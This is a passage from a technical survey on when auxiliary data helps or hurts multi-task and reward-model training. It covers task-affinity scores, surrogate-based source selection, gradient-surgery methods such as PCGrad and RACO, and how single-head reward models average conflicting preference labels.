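The measured effect of auxiliary data also depends on the baseline. The small network trained jointly on two tasks did 1.15% worse on average than two half-size networks, and 7.56% worse than two full-size ones. A developer who will discard the auxiliary head should compare with the full-size network, because the two models then need the same compute to run.

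Pairwise results can help predict the effect of larger groups. Standley and colleagues estimated a task's performance in a group by averaging its performance in the pairs, and the groupings they chose this way were close to the best possible. But accuracy can also change erratically as a group grows. *Model Zoo* (2021) describes an experiment that added image classification tasks one at a time. Training in a group of 11 improved accuracy on one target task, but that accuracy dropped sharply when the twelfth task was added, improved with the fourteenth and fell again with the seventeenth.

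### Measuring how one task's steps change another's loss

Fifty, Amid and colleagues (2021), in *Efficiently Identifying Task Groupings for Multi-Task Learning*, need only one training run to score every pair. They train all tasks together and pause at intervals to make a trial update. For a gold and an auxiliary task, the procedure is:

1. Compute the gold loss on the current batch.
2. Take one gradient step on the shared parameters, using only the auxiliary loss.
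3. Compute the gold loss again on the same batch, with the gold head unchanged.
4. Undo the step and continue the normal training.

The look-ahead affinity is

affinity = 1 − (gold loss after the step / gold loss before the step)

If a training step on the auxiliary data lowers the gold loss from 0.600 to 0.594, a 1% reduction, the affinity is 0.01. The final score is the average affinity over training. For small steps, the affinity is roughly proportional to the inner product of the two tasks' gradients, so it is negative when the gradients conflict.

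On nine attributes from CelebA, a dataset of labelled photographs of faces, the method found groupings 22 times faster than the pairwise method of Standley and colleagues, which trains on every pair of attributes. Trial updates at every tenth step gave groupings as good as trial updates at every step.

A positive affinity does not guarantee a positive transfer gain. It means that an auxiliary step is better for the gold task than no step, whereas the transfer gain compares joint training with a complete gold-only run. Suppose two linear tasks share a large part of their weights. Early in training, steps on either task teach the model the shared part, so the affinity is positive. The auxiliary task pulls the model away from the gold weights only after the model has learned that part. Fifty and colleagues observed that all their tasks had similar, positive affinities in the first steps. They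 also give simple quadratic losses for which the partner with the higher affinity leads to a worse result.

Their main evidence that the score identifies good partners is a correlation of 0.93, across nine attributes, between the accuracy gained with the partner the score selected and the accuracy gained with the best partner, both relative to a random choice. The score selected the best partner for two attributes and the worst for one. Much of the correlation comes from a single attribute, whose accuracy could improve far more than that of the others. Without that attribute, the correlation calculated from their figures is about 0.63.

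Later papers ran a more demanding test, correlating the score with the measured gain across all pairs. *Ensemble Prediction of Task Affinity for Efficient Multi-Task Learning* (Ayman, Mukhopadhyay and Laszka, 2026) found a correlation of only 0.16 on the same nine attributes, and between 0.10 and 0.43 on three other datasets. *It's a Match!* (Azorin, Gallo and colleagues, 2023) compared six relatedness scores on the five Taskonomy tasks. Across all pairs, the correlation with the true gain was −0.02 for look-ahead affinity, −0.08 for the cosine between gradients and −0.15 for the similarity of trained networks' features.

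Label injection was the best of the six, with a correlation of 0.47. It gives the target's model the auxiliary label as an extra input and measures how much the model improves. It identified the best partner for four of the five tasks. But scoring all pairs this way took as much computation as training all the pairs and measuring the gains directly.

A weakly predictive score can still be of some use. When Ayman and colleagues split the nine face attributes into two groups by look-ahead affinity, the total error was 49.67, compared with 50.02 for training everything together and 49.27 for the best possible split. Splitting by affinity thus gave nearly half of the possible improvement, although the error of joint training varied by about 0.4 between runs.

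Ayman and colleagues get better predictions by adding a few real measurements. They compute a similar gradient-based score, then train on five or ten groups of tasks and measure the gains. They use these measurements to convert scores into predicted gains and to correct the remaining errors. With ten groups, predicted and true gains correlated at 0.45 to 0.84 on the four datasets, compared with 0.05 to 0.47 for look-ahead affinity.

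### Fitting a score to many subsets

The surrogate-model method of Li and colleagues relies entirely on measured results. A surrogate model is a simple formula that approximates the outcome of an expensive experiment, in this case the target loss after joint training. The method has four steps:

1. Draw random subsets of the sources, all of the same size.
2. For each subset, train a model on those sources and the target, and record its loss on held-out target data.
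3. Fit a linear regression that approximates each recorded loss by the sum of one score per source in the subset. A low score marks a helpful source.
4. Keep the sources whose scores fall below a threshold, and train the final model on them and the target. Validation data determines the threshold.

Consider three sources, A, B and C, and subsets of two. Suppose the gold loss is 0.50 with A and B, 0.62 with A and C, and 0.66 with B and C. The scores must then satisfy

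A + B = 0.50, A + C = 0.62, B + C = 0.66

which gives A = 0.23, B = 0.27 and C = 0.39. A threshold of 0.30 keeps A and B. If the gold-only loss is 0.58, this selection lowers it by 0.08.

Pairing each source separately with the target might have led to a different choice. If the gold loss were 0.53 with A alone and 0.59 with B alone, a developer would reject B, even though A and B together give the lowest loss. The surrogate avoids this mistake because it evaluates each source in combination with others.

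The scores are only useful for comparing subsets of the same size. In the example, they add up to 0.89 for all three sources, which is not a credible forecast, and to zero for no sources. This is why the method needs a threshold from validation data. Three sources and three subsets also allow a perfect fit, so the example can't test whether the effects add up. Ten sources have 252 subsets of five, which leaves plenty for testing.

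On subsets not used to fit the regression, the predicted and true performances had a Spearman correlation of 0.8, averaged over 16 target tasks. This measure compares rankings, and 1 means perfect agreement. Li and colleagues also tested how well the surrogate distinguished positive from negative transfer, using the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and is lowered by both false alarms and missed cases. The score averaged about 0.8, roughly four times as high as for earlier approximations based on pairs.

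The largest test used 164 labelling functions, programs that label text automatically and often contradict each other. The method dropped four of them and accuracy rose from 89.0% to 93.5%, so a few bad sources can do considerable damage. Both figures rely on auxiliary data, so the difference is not a transfer gain over target-only training.

Another experiment did include a baseline trained on target data alone. For language tasks with 24 possible sources, the method usually kept only three or four. On one task, which required working out what a pronoun refers to, accuracy was 60.0% with target data alone, 58.2% with all the sources and 65.4% with the selected ones. Its evaluation set had only 104 examples, but the selected sources also beat target-only training on the other four language tasks.

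The main drawback is the number of training runs. Li and colleagues found that up to eight subsets per source were enough. On one dataset with 26 sources, the procedure took 31 hours, compared with 1.9 hours for training once on everything. Using 40% of the data and 20% of the training epochs for each subset reduced the 31 hours to 3.8 and lowered accuracy by about half a percentage point.

The method's reliability also varies between datasets. In Ayman and colleagues' tests, the surrogate's F1 score was 0.92 for classifying molecules, 0.81 for predicting bus ridership, 0.61 for face attributes and 0.18 for forecasting time series from electricity transformers. They trained on only three or four subsets per task, which may partly explain the lower scores.

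### Why no single number can describe a pair

Training on surface normal prediction helps segmentation, but training on segmentation hurts normal prediction. A symmetric measure, such as the covariance similarity score or the cosine between gradients, gives the same value in both directions, so it can't predict both results.

Asymmetry can arise even if the distance between two tasks is the only thing that separates them. Take the linear model with 100 features and noise variance 0.25, and suppose one task has 300 examples, the other has 1,000, and the squared distance between their true weights is 0.15. Pooling the data changes the excess risk as follows:

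| Target | Risk alone | Risk after pooling |
|---|---|---|
| Task with 300 examples | 0.125 | 0.112 |
| Task with 1,000 examples | 0.028 | 0.031 |

The smaller task benefits from transfer because its own estimate is noisy, while the larger task's estimate is already too accurate to gain from it. Distance between the tasks is therefore not enough to predict whether transfer will help, because the outcome also depends on how much the target task's estimate can still improve.

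In neural networks, which tasks help each other also depends on the details of training. When Fifty and colleagues doubled the learning rate, the best groupings of the face attributes changed. At the original learning rate, the new groupings were 1.2% to 3.2% less accurate than the original ones. Azorin and colleagues repeated the pairwise experiment with the same small network design but fewer images, and found that segmentation helped normals by about 1%, whereas Standley and colleagues had found a loss of 11.3%. A relatedness score therefore applies to a particular model, dataset size and training recipe, and a developer who changes any of these may have to measure it again.

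### Measures for preference data

The experiments above used ordinary prediction tasks, including text classification and tasks on images and census records. Preference data allows three further measures, each of which detects a different part of the problem.

**Label agreement.** If both sources have labelled the same pairs, a developer can test directly for model shift by counting how often the labels match. This is easy when the auxiliary source is a language model, because it can label the existing gold pairs. With 200 shared pairs and 70% agreement, the standard error is about three percentage points.

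The overall agreement rate can hide the disagreements that matter. Suppose a language model agrees with physicians on 85% of ordinary pairs but on only 20% of pairs where the shorter answer is better, which make up a fifth of the data. Its overall agreement rate is 72%. A source that errs at random on 28% of pairs has the same rate but is much less harmful. Developers should therefore calculate agreement separately for recognisable types of pair. They also need to know how often two gold raters agree, since 72% is a good result if physicians agree with each other only 75% of the time.

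Agreement also does not measure feature drift, which can occur even if the sources never contradict each other. A source that reverses every gold label has zero agreement but can still help if it has its own head. Label injection would detect the value of such a source, because a reversed label is as informative as a correct one.

In cross-evaluation, a developer trains one reward model on each source and tests all of them on gold comparisons. This does not require shared pairs. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* applies a strict version to reward models that learn from a weaker model's labels. It uses no target examples to train the weaker model, generate the labels or tune the reward head. It then tests each reward model on held-out comparisons from that model's own source and on comparisons from other sources.

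If a reward model is accurate on its own source but inaccurate on gold comparisons, there is a mismatch, which could come from the labels or the inputs. Comparing the two sources' labels on the same gold pairs can help to tell which. If the labels agree but the model still does badly on those pairs, its training data probably lacked similar prompts or answers. Cross-evaluation also tests each source alone, so it can't show what a source would add to the gold data. Choosing sources this way would rule out the source that reverses every label, and might favour one that only repeats what the model can already learn from the gold data.

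A probe is a small classifier trained on a model's frozen features to predict some property of an answer, such as whether it is correct. If the probe succeeds, the features contain that information. Probing a backbone before and after joint training could reveal feature drift, which label agreement can't detect.

Huo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Preference Representations*, built probes for harmlessness, helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. No reward model they tested ranked high on all six. They also trained ten reward models on between 50,000 and 400,000 comparisons and used each to train a language model. For every property, probe accuracy had a correlation above 0.8 with the resulting language model's win rate against the original. However, the ten reward models differed in data quantity and base model, either of which could improve both probe accuracy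 and win rate. The experiment did not compare joint training with gold-only training.

Probe accuracy should be compared with the accuracy of always guessing the more common label. In the easier version of the complexity test, five reward models all scored exactly 90.9%, which suggests that their probes did little more than guess that label. A good probe result also doesn't guarantee that joint training will work well. In Kang's alloy experiments, frozen resistivity features predicted hardness well, but joint training on the same data did much worse. A probe also can't detect label conflict in a single head, because a model can contain the right features and still weight them wrongly.

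Little of the work from 2025 and 2026 tests relatedness measures on preference data. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) comes close. It describes reward heads on a frozen language model, each trained on 10,000 comparisons from one of four public datasets and tested on one of the four, UltraFeedback. The size of the score differences between answers helped explain the heads' accuracy, as did connectivity, a measure of how well the training comparisons link up with the test distribution. Because each head learned from a single dataset and the backbone was frozen, the experiment could not show a transfer gain from joint training or feature drift.

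A developer with only a few auxiliary sources may not need a predictive score. Five sources give 32 possible training sets, including gold data alone, and short runs on samples can narrow these down. But the developer may then pick a winner by luck. If all 32 models were equally good and their measured accuracies had independent errors of two percentage points, the best would appear about four points better than average. Testing every model on the same comparisons makes the errors partly shared, which reduces this effect, but an unbiased estimate of the winner's transfer gain still requires gold comparisons that were not used to choose it.

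## Do conflicting gradients cause negative transfer?

Gradient-based scores were poor predictors of which tasks help each other, but the idea behind them has led to a family of training methods. These methods assume that joint training does harm because two tasks' gradients pull the shared parameters in opposite directions. If that is right, a developer may not need better auxiliary data, because the training algorithm can remove the conflict at every step.

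A short calculation shows what conflict does to a single step. Write g for the gradient of the gold loss on the shared parameters and a for the gradient of the auxiliary loss. Joint training moves the parameters a small distance η against g + λa, which changes the gold loss by approximately

−η × (‖g‖² + λ g·a)

If the gradients conflict, g·a is negative, and the gold loss falls more slowly than it would after the same step on gold data alone. The loss rises only if λ|g·a| is greater than ‖g‖², which usually requires a large auxiliary gradient or a large λ. With preference data, λ can easily be large. If an unweighted pool has a hundred auxiliary comparisons for every gold one, the average auxiliary gradient effectively has a weight of λ = 100.

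### PCGrad

In *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*, Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020) argue that conflicting gradients cause harm when one is also much larger than the other and the loss has high curvature, which means that its gradient changes quickly along the step. They accept that conflict alone does no damage, since the sum of the gradients is still the right direction for lowering the total loss. When all three conditions hold, the larger gradient dominates the update. Because of the curvature, the step then helps the dominant task less than its gradient suggests and hurts the other task more. In a two-dimensional example with two deep, curved valleys, the standard optimiser Adam stalled at a point where all three conditions held.

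Their remedy, PCGrad (short for "projecting conflicting gradients"), changes each training step as follows:

1. Compute each task's gradient on the shared parameters.
2. For each task i, go through the other tasks in random order. If task i's gradient has a negative inner product with task j's, remove the part that opposes task j: gᵢ ← gᵢ − (gᵢ·gⱼ / ‖gⱼ‖²) gⱼ. Otherwise leave gᵢ alone.
3. Add up the adjusted gradients and give the sum to the usual optimiser.

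Suppose the gold gradient is (1, 0) and the proxy gradient is (−2, 1). Their inner product is −2, so they conflict. Their sum is (−1, 1), which has an inner product of −1 with the gold gradient, so a step down the sum raises the gold loss. PCGrad replaces the two gradients with

gold: (1, 0) − (−2/5) × (−2, 1) = (0.2, 0.4)

proxy: (−2, 1) − (−2/1) × (1, 0) = (0, 1)

The new sum is (0.2, 1.4). Its inner products with the original gradients are 0.2 for gold and 1 for proxy, so a small step now lowers both losses. The gold loss falls only a fifth as fast as it would with the gold gradient alone, because PCGrad treats the two tasks as equally important. A developer who cares only about the gold task could project just the proxy gradient. The sum would then be (1, 0) + (0, 1) = (1, 1), and the gold loss would fall as fast as with the gold gradient alone.

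Yu and colleagues report large benefits from the method, including an absolute improvement of more than 30% in multi-task reinforcement learning.

### Projection as a choice of weights

The vector (0.2, 1.4) also equals 3 × (1, 0) + 1.4 × (−2, 1), so in this step PCGrad does the same as a weighted sum with λ = 1.4/3, or about 0.47, and a larger step size. Any λ below 0.5 would have lowered the gold loss, and any λ between 0.4 and 0.5 would have lowered both losses.

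Several related optimisers also amount to a choice of weights. Kurin, De Palma and colleagues (2022), in *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning*, set out their formulas, and applying three of these to the example gives similar answers:

| Method | Rule for combining the gradients | λ in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | Every task counts equally | 1 |
| PCGrad | Remove the opposing part of each gradient, then add | 0.47 |
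| IMTL-G | Make the same angle with every task's gradient | 0.45 |
| MGDA | Take the shortest weighted average of the gradients | 0.43 |

(The value for MGDA leaves out the rescaling that its implementation applies first.) These methods differ from scalarization, which uses a fixed weighted sum, mainly in choosing new weights at every step. GradDrop instead treats each parameter separately and randomly drops some of the tasks' gradients where they have opposite signs.

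With two tasks, PCGrad stops wherever the gradients point in exactly opposite directions, because each projection then removes the entire gradient. Yu and colleagues prove that if both losses are convex and the steps are small, the method converges either to the minimum of the total loss or to such a point. They expect minibatch noise to keep training from getting stuck there in practice.

Two tasks' gradients are also exactly opposed at any compromise, meaning a point where neither task can improve without hurting the other and neither has reached its own minimum. The minimum of the total loss is one such point. For convex losses, projection can therefore change which compromise training ends at, but it can't reach a result that is better than every compromise.

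A second theorem gives conditions under which one PCGrad step leaves a lower total loss than an ordinary step. Let L be the fastest rate at which the gradient of the total loss can change. The conditions require a step size of at least 2/L, whereas the convergence theorem requires one of at most 1/L, so the two guarantees never apply to the same step. Both also concern the total loss, and a lower total loss does not always mean a lower gold loss.

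### Conflicting gradients and conflicting labels

Gradients can conflict even when two tasks have the same true weights. Suppose a linear model's weights differ from the true weights by (1, 0). A gold example has the features (1, 2), an auxiliary example has the features (1, −2), and neither label contains noise. The model's prediction is off by 1 on both. With half the squared error as the loss, the gradients are (1, 2) and (1, −2), which conflict because their inner product is −3. But their sum is (2, 0), which points along the error in the weights, so training on both examples is better than training on either one alone.

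Contradictory labels, on the other hand, always produce conflict in a reward model with one head. Let d be the score of answer A minus the score of answer B, and let ∇d be its gradient with respect to the model's parameters. If the gold label favours A and the auxiliary label favours B, the two Bradley–Terry gradients are

gold: −(1 − σ(d)) ∇d

auxiliary: σ(d) ∇d

The gold and auxiliary gradients for this pair point in exactly opposite directions, so PCGrad reduces both to zero. If a batch held only this pair, the model would learn nothing, despite the gold label. Projecting only the auxiliary gradient would let the model follow the gold label, but so would deleting the auxiliary label. Real batches contain many pairs, so the cancellation is only partial.

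### Tuned weights do as well as special optimisers

If conflict causes the harm, then methods that remove it should beat a well-chosen weighted sum. Two groups tested this in 2022.

Kurin and colleagues compared the plain sum of the losses with PCGrad, MGDA, IMTL, GradDrop and two methods that draw the weights at random. They used standard regularization from single-task training, chose models on validation data and reported results on test data. Several earlier papers had reported validation results, which makes overfitting harder to notice. On Multi-MNIST, a simple two-task benchmark, the confidence intervals from ten runs overlapped for all methods, and the plain sum was among the fastest. Across their supervised and reinforcement learning benchmarks, none of the other methods consistently beat the plain sum. They suggest that these methods work partly as regularizers, so ordinary regularization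 can replace them.

Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022), in *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?*, studied translation from English. They trained models on both French and Chinese, varying the weights by making French between 10% and 90% of the examples. This traced out the Pareto front, the set of results where one language can improve only at the other's expense. They then trained models with PCGrad, MGDA, GradNorm, IMTL and random weights, tuning the learning rate for each. All of these methods produced results on the same front as the fixed weights. In most runs, the weights chosen by PCGrad and the other adaptive methods hardly changed, so these methods were in effect using fixed weights too.

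Another of their experiments, which paired 610,000 Romanian examples with 41 million French ones, looks more like combining a small gold set with a large auxiliary one. A fixed split of about 30% to 70% gave the best test results for both languages, so there was no trade-off. The special optimisers settled on nearly equal weights and did significantly worse on test data. On the training loss, they were again just points on the trade-off front. A method that balances gradients during training cannot determine how much regularization a scarce task needs.

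Xin and colleagues also show how a false advantage can arise. They simulated tuning the learning rate over three values, each ten times the last, and repeated this from different starting values. The best result varied six to seven times as much across starting values as across random seeds. If a new optimiser beats a baseline only because the baseline's learning rate was coarsely tuned, running more seeds will not reveal the mistake.

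The special optimisers also take more computation, since most of them need a separate gradient for each task. In the translation experiments, this slowed training from about 12 steps per second to about 5. Training a model with four times as many layers for the same time improved translation for both languages.

When the losses are convex, every point on the Pareto front minimizes some weighted sum of them, so no algorithm can outperform the right fixed weights if training runs to convergence. Neural network losses are generally not convex, but if a reward model has a frozen backbone and a linear head, its Bradley–Terry loss is convex in the head's weights. For such a model, a fixed λ can achieve any combination of gold and auxiliary training losses that gradient surgery can.

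An optimiser that found good weights in a single run would still save a developer from having to search for them. However, in the French and Chinese experiment, the ranking of the optimisers depended on how much each language counted in the evaluation. MGDA came first when French made up 90% of the score, while PCGrad and GradNorm did better when the languages counted equally. A developer with gold preferences puts all the evaluation weight on one task, and most of these methods were not designed for that.

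Both studies mainly compare methods of joint training. They give good reason to doubt that gradient surgery improves on tuning, but they don't establish whether conflicting gradients explain why joint training sometimes does worse than training on one task.

### Comparing models at equal training loss

Joint training can hurt a target task in two ways. It may fail to reduce the loss on the target task's training examples, or it may reduce that loss but produce a model that does badly on new examples. *Can Optimization Trajectories Explain Multi-Task Transfer?* (Mueller, Dredze and Andrews, 2024) separated the two by comparing single-task and multi-task models at the same training loss. If conflicting gradients only make the loss harder to reduce, the models compared this way should perform equally well on new examples.

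Their simplest test uses FashionMNIST, a set of small greyscale images of clothing in ten classes. They split it into two halves of 25,000 images, using the first as the target task and the second as the auxiliary task. The auxiliary labels were correct in one run and randomly shuffled in another. Each task had its own head on a shared backbone.

The correctly labelled half improved test accuracy on the target, and the shuffled half reduced it. Both effects appeared at equal training loss and early in training, when the loss was still more than a thousand times its final value of about 0.0001. Since the heads were separate, the harm must have come from feature drift rather than label conflict.

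Mueller and colleagues found the same early gaps on four other image and text benchmarks. Joint training usually ended at a higher training loss than single-task training, as the conflict hypothesis predicts. But the difference in test performance appeared long before training ended, so stopping too soon can't have caused it.

They next tested whether the gaps could be explained by how sharply the loss rises when the parameters shift slightly, how much the gradients vary between examples, or how large the gradients become early in training. Earlier work had linked all three to test performance in single-task models. On FashionMNIST, these measures were as good as or better than in single-task training, with both the helpful and the harmful auxiliary task. On CIFAR-100, which they divided into 20 small image classification tasks, joint training made the loss sharper both for the fruit and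 vegetables task, where accuracy fell by 8.8 points, and for the large herbivores task, where it rose by 3.9.

To test conflict directly, they trained each of three CIFAR-100 target tasks with different random sets of partner tasks, up to 20 tasks in all. They recorded the cosine similarity between the target's gradient and the gradient of the summed loss. Low similarity was associated with worse values on all three measures of training, but it had almost no correlation with test accuracy. When the target task was classifying fish, the partners that produced the lowest similarity also produced the highest accuracy.

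This similarity is an imperfect measure of conflict. If K tasks have gradients of equal size at right angles to each other, the cosine between any one of them and their sum is 1/√K. That is 0.71 for two tasks and 0.22 for 20, even though no two gradients conflict. A low value can just mean that the other tasks outweigh the target. The same experiments with PCGrad don't have this problem, and they also count against the hypothesis. On CIFAR-100, PCGrad significantly changed the accuracy of only four tasks, improving some and worsening others, and all four ended with a higher minimum training loss than under the plain sum.

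### Conflict in large language models

Work published in 2026 extends these questions to language models. Most of it uses reinforcement learning to train policies, the models that write answers. Reward models instead learn from a fixed set of comparisons, so the results may not apply to them directly.

Lu and Jiang (2026), in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, found severe harm with hardly any conflict. They trained small language models on mathematics problems with separate rewards for a correct answer, a clear layout and a short response. They counted an objective as suffering interference if it fell from its peak by more than the noise and by more than 15% of its range while another objective improved. They ran ten training methods on each of three models. Accuracy suffered interference in 19 of the 30 runs, 18 of them on the two Qwen2.5 models.

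A single-objective baseline confirms that this was negative transfer. Qwen2.5-1.5B's final test accuracy was 53.5% when trained on accuracy alone and 35.9% when trained on all three rewards with equal weights. Its responses averaged 505 tokens in the first case and 113 in the second, so the brevity reward probably cut into the reasoning. Even so, the cosine similarities between the three objectives' gradients were mostly zero or positive throughout training.

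If no gradients conflict, a small enough step cannot reduce any of the training rewards. The fall in accuracy must therefore come from something the similarities don't measure, such as larger steps, noise in the gradient estimates, or differences between training and test problems.

Four of the ten methods use gradients to balance the objectives, and they did not reliably help. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, accuracy fell 42 points from its peak with MGDA and 14 points with equal weights. On Qwen3-1.7B, a newer model, only equal weights caused interference. The gradient-based methods avoided it, but so did methods that only reweight the rewards. The ten methods did not include PCGrad.

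Two gradients can also conflict in parts of the network even when their overall similarity is near zero. If their inner product is −3 in one layer and +3 in another, the total is zero. *Local Conflict, Targeted Repair* (Ding, Xiong and Yang, 2026) reports this pattern in joint reinforcement learning on mathematics, code, question answering and creative writing. For mathematics and question answering, the similarity over the whole model stayed close to zero, while the gradients consistently conflicted in some modules and consistently agreed in others.

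Ding and colleagues also trained on the four domains in sequence. The question-answering stage lowered the mathematics score from 66.5 to 59.9. Undoing a selected part of that stage's update, with a budget of 9.8%, recovered 57% of the lost points and had little effect on the question-answering score. Much of the damage was therefore in a small part of the network. But they selected that part by how active it was in both domains and how far it had moved, as well as by the direction of the change. They also made the repair after training, so it doesn't show that removing conflict during training would have prevented the damage.

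Cai, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery*, did remove conflict during training. They trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B on mathematics and chat, with a reward model scoring the chat answers. On Llama, the two domains' gradients often conflicted. Their method applies PCGrad to each module separately, so a conflict in one module leaves the gradients in the others unchanged. They compared it with PCGrad on the whole model and with plain mixing of equal numbers of prompts:

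| Model | Training method | Mathematics | Chat | Average over all benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | Plain mixing | 34.1 | 23.4 | 25.9 |
| Llama | PCGrad, whole model | 37.3 | 28.5 | 30.1 |
| Llama | PCGrad, by module | 33.5 | 32.8 | 30.2 |
| Qwen | Plain mixing | 58.9 | 38.0 | 40.4 |
| Qwen | PCGrad, whole model | 58.7 | 49.4 | 44.2 |
| Qwen | PCGrad, by module | 60.0 | 50.6 | 44.9 |

Removing gradient conflict improved held-out results on both models. Removing it module by module, rather than across the whole model, added little to the overall average with two domains but more with a third, instruction following. With all three domains, Llama averaged 27.3 with plain mixing, 30.3 with gradient surgery on the whole model and 32.6 with gradient surgery by module.

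However, the gains are uneven. On Qwen, whole-model surgery raised the score on one chat benchmark, AlpacaEval 2, from 26.2 to 62.5, while scores on the other two chat benchmarks fell slightly. The baseline also used equal proportions and settings from earlier papers, so better mixing weights might achieve part of the gain. Cai and colleagues tried plain mixing on Qwen with 10% and 90% mathematics, but even at 90%, the model scored below one trained only on mathematics. Changing the weights alone is therefore less likely to fix the problem, although they tested only three proportions.

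*SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) suggests that such results may not carry over from reinforcement learning to other kinds of training. Zhu, Jin and colleagues trained models separately on mathematics, science, logic and code, then compared how the parameters changed. After reinforcement learning, the changes for different tasks were almost exactly at right angles, with cosine similarities around 0.00001. After supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate fixed answers, the similarities ranged from about 0.1 to 1 in absolute value, and some pairs of tasks moved the parameters in opposite directions.

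Joint supervised training nevertheless did almost no harm. Across six benchmarks, models fine-tuned on the mixture scored on average 0.3 points lower than models fine-tuned on a single task at 1.5 billion parameters, and 0.9 points higher at 7 billion. Large losses appeared only when Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned on one task after another, or trained separate models and merged them. They did not test gradient surgery on the mixture, but there was little harm for it to remove.

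Reward models are trained on data fixed in advance, as in the supervised case, so developers shouldn't expect the nearly perpendicular updates that Zhu and colleagues found with reinforcement learning. They also shouldn't assume that overlapping or opposed updates mean joint training will fail.

### Conflict-averse training on preference losses

*Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) is the closest of these studies to reward modelling. It uses direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. The DPO loss is the Bradley–Terry loss where each answer's score is a constant times the log of the ratio of its probability under the trained model to its probability under the original model.

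Chen and colleagues took 92,858 pairs of summaries of Reddit posts and gave each pair two labels. One was a human judgement of quality, and the other always favoured the shorter summary. The labels contradicted each other on 60% of the pairs.

RACO starts from the weighted sum of the two gradients and adds a correction of limited size in the direction that most helps whichever objective would improve least. Without further limits, the correction tended to favour the objective the developer had marked as less important, so RACO caps each objective's share of the correction at its assigned weight.

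The metric was the average probability that the model gave to the preferred summary under each set of labels, measured on 2,000 held-out pairs. With unequal weights, the plain weighted loss generally improved the more heavily weighted objective and worsened the other, while RACO improved both. RACO also achieved better trade-offs between the two objectives than the weighted loss across five weight settings on Qwen3-4B and Llama3.1-8B. Because the baseline also covered a range of weights, this is better evidence that removing conflicts helps than a comparison with equal weights would be.

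A second task, balancing helpfulness and harmlessness, gave more mixed results. A language model compared RACO's answers with those of two other methods on each of four models. When helpfulness had a weight of 0.8, RACO won more than half the time in all eight comparisons. With equal weights, it won slightly less than half the time in three of them.

In the summary experiment, a pair is disputed when the better summary is the longer one. The model gives the quality and brevity labels on such a pair probabilities of σ(d) and σ(−d), which always add up to 1, so training can only move probability from one label to the other. If the averages for quality and brevity both rise, the model must have improved on pairs where the shorter summary was also the better one. RACO's advantage therefore comes from the model learning more from these undisputed pairs, or losing less of what it had learned from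 them.

The same limit applies to a single-head reward model, whatever the optimiser. Conflict-averse training might still help the model learn from the pairs that gold and auxiliary raters agree on. Chen and colleagues did not compare RACO with training on the quality labels alone, so we can't tell from their results whether adding the second set of labels helped or hurt quality.

### Cause or symptom?

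Conflicting gradients might cause negative transfer by sending training in a poor direction. If so, removing the conflict should give better results than any fixed weighting of the two sources. Alternatively, the conflict and the negative transfer might both arise because the auxiliary and gold preferences differ. In that case, removing the conflict only selects another compromise between them, which changing the weighting could also do.

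The second explanation is more convincing for disagreements in a single head, where opposed labels on a disputed pair directly produce opposed gradients. It also fits the translation experiments, in which the special optimisers reached only compromises that fixed weights could reach too. Finally, it fits the evidence that gradient conflict doesn't reliably indicate negative transfer, since gradients can conflict when two tasks agree, and Lu and Jiang's models lost accuracy with little conflict.

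Experiments on large language models give the first explanation more support. Cai and colleagues improved held-out scores by removing conflict, and Chen and colleagues did better than a range of fixed weights. Neither result rules out the kind of tuning effect that Xin and colleagues found. RACO has an extra setting for the size of its correction, which Chen and colleagues tuned for each model family. But reweighting alone does not seem to explain either result, and both come from much larger networks than those in the 2022 studies. Conflict may matter more in larger networks, or in particular modules of them.

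The evidence is weakest for feature drift in a reward model with separate heads. The experiment with shuffled FashionMNIST labels shows that an auxiliary task can damage shared features, but gradient conflict did not predict the size of such effects on CIFAR-100. Image classifiers also learn their features largely from scratch, whereas a reward model starts with a pretrained backbone, so the effects could be smaller or take longer to appear. The policy studies use pretrained backbones, but in reinforcement learning the model generates its own training examples, so the gradients change as its answers change.

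A direct test would use the same gold and auxiliary comparisons to train reward models in three ways: on the gold data alone, on a weighted sum of the gold and auxiliary losses with a finely tuned λ, and with the auxiliary gradient projected. All three would need equally careful tuning. If projection beat the best λ, conflict during training would be at least part of the cause. MORE, a related method, reweights preference datasets while a reward model trains, but reweighting alone can't separate the two explanations.

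In the meantime, tuning λ is a first step that takes less compute, because each run needs only one combined gradient per step. The search can also include values close to zero, which nearly remove the auxiliary data's influence. PCGrad's symmetric projection lacks that option, and when the gradients conflict, it alters the gold gradient too, however unreliable the auxiliary source is.

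## What happens when one reward model is trained on several sets of preferences?

A reward model with one head gives each answer a single score, so when its training sources rank two answers differently, its scores can't match them all. How it scores those answers depends largely on how many labels each source supplies.

### One pair, two groups of raters

Suppose gold raters prefer answer A to answer B 80% of the time, while proxy raters prefer A only 30% of the time. A developer pools nine proxy labels with every gold one. The share of the pool that favours A is then

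0.1 × 80% + 0.9 × 30% = 35%

A reward model with a single head learns the share of pooled labels that prefer A over B. That share is 35%, so the model gives A a 35% chance of winning and ranks B higher. Collecting more labels in the same proportions doesn't help, because the share stays the same.

Changing the proportions does help. The table shows what the model learns about this pair as the gold share of the pool varies, and what that costs on gold labels:

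| Gold share of the pool | Predicted probability that A wins | Ranking | Average loss on gold labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 80% | A first | 0.500 |
| 50% | 55% | A first | 0.638 |
| 40% | 50% | Tie | 0.693 |
| 10% | 35% | B first | 0.926 |

The pooled model ranks the pair correctly only if gold labels make up more than 40% of the mix. With nine proxy labels for each gold label, the developer would have to give each gold label more than six times the weight of a proxy label. Below 40%, the pooled model does worse on gold labels than a model that predicts 50% for the pair.

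### Three answers and the Borda count

With more than two answers, the order of A and B also depends on how often each beats the others. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proved that a reward model trained on pooled comparisons ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each answer by its average probability of beating another answer. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons between randomly chosen pairs and a model that can give each answer any score. It covers any hidden context, which is anything that affects the labels but isn't in the model's input, such as which source a label came from.

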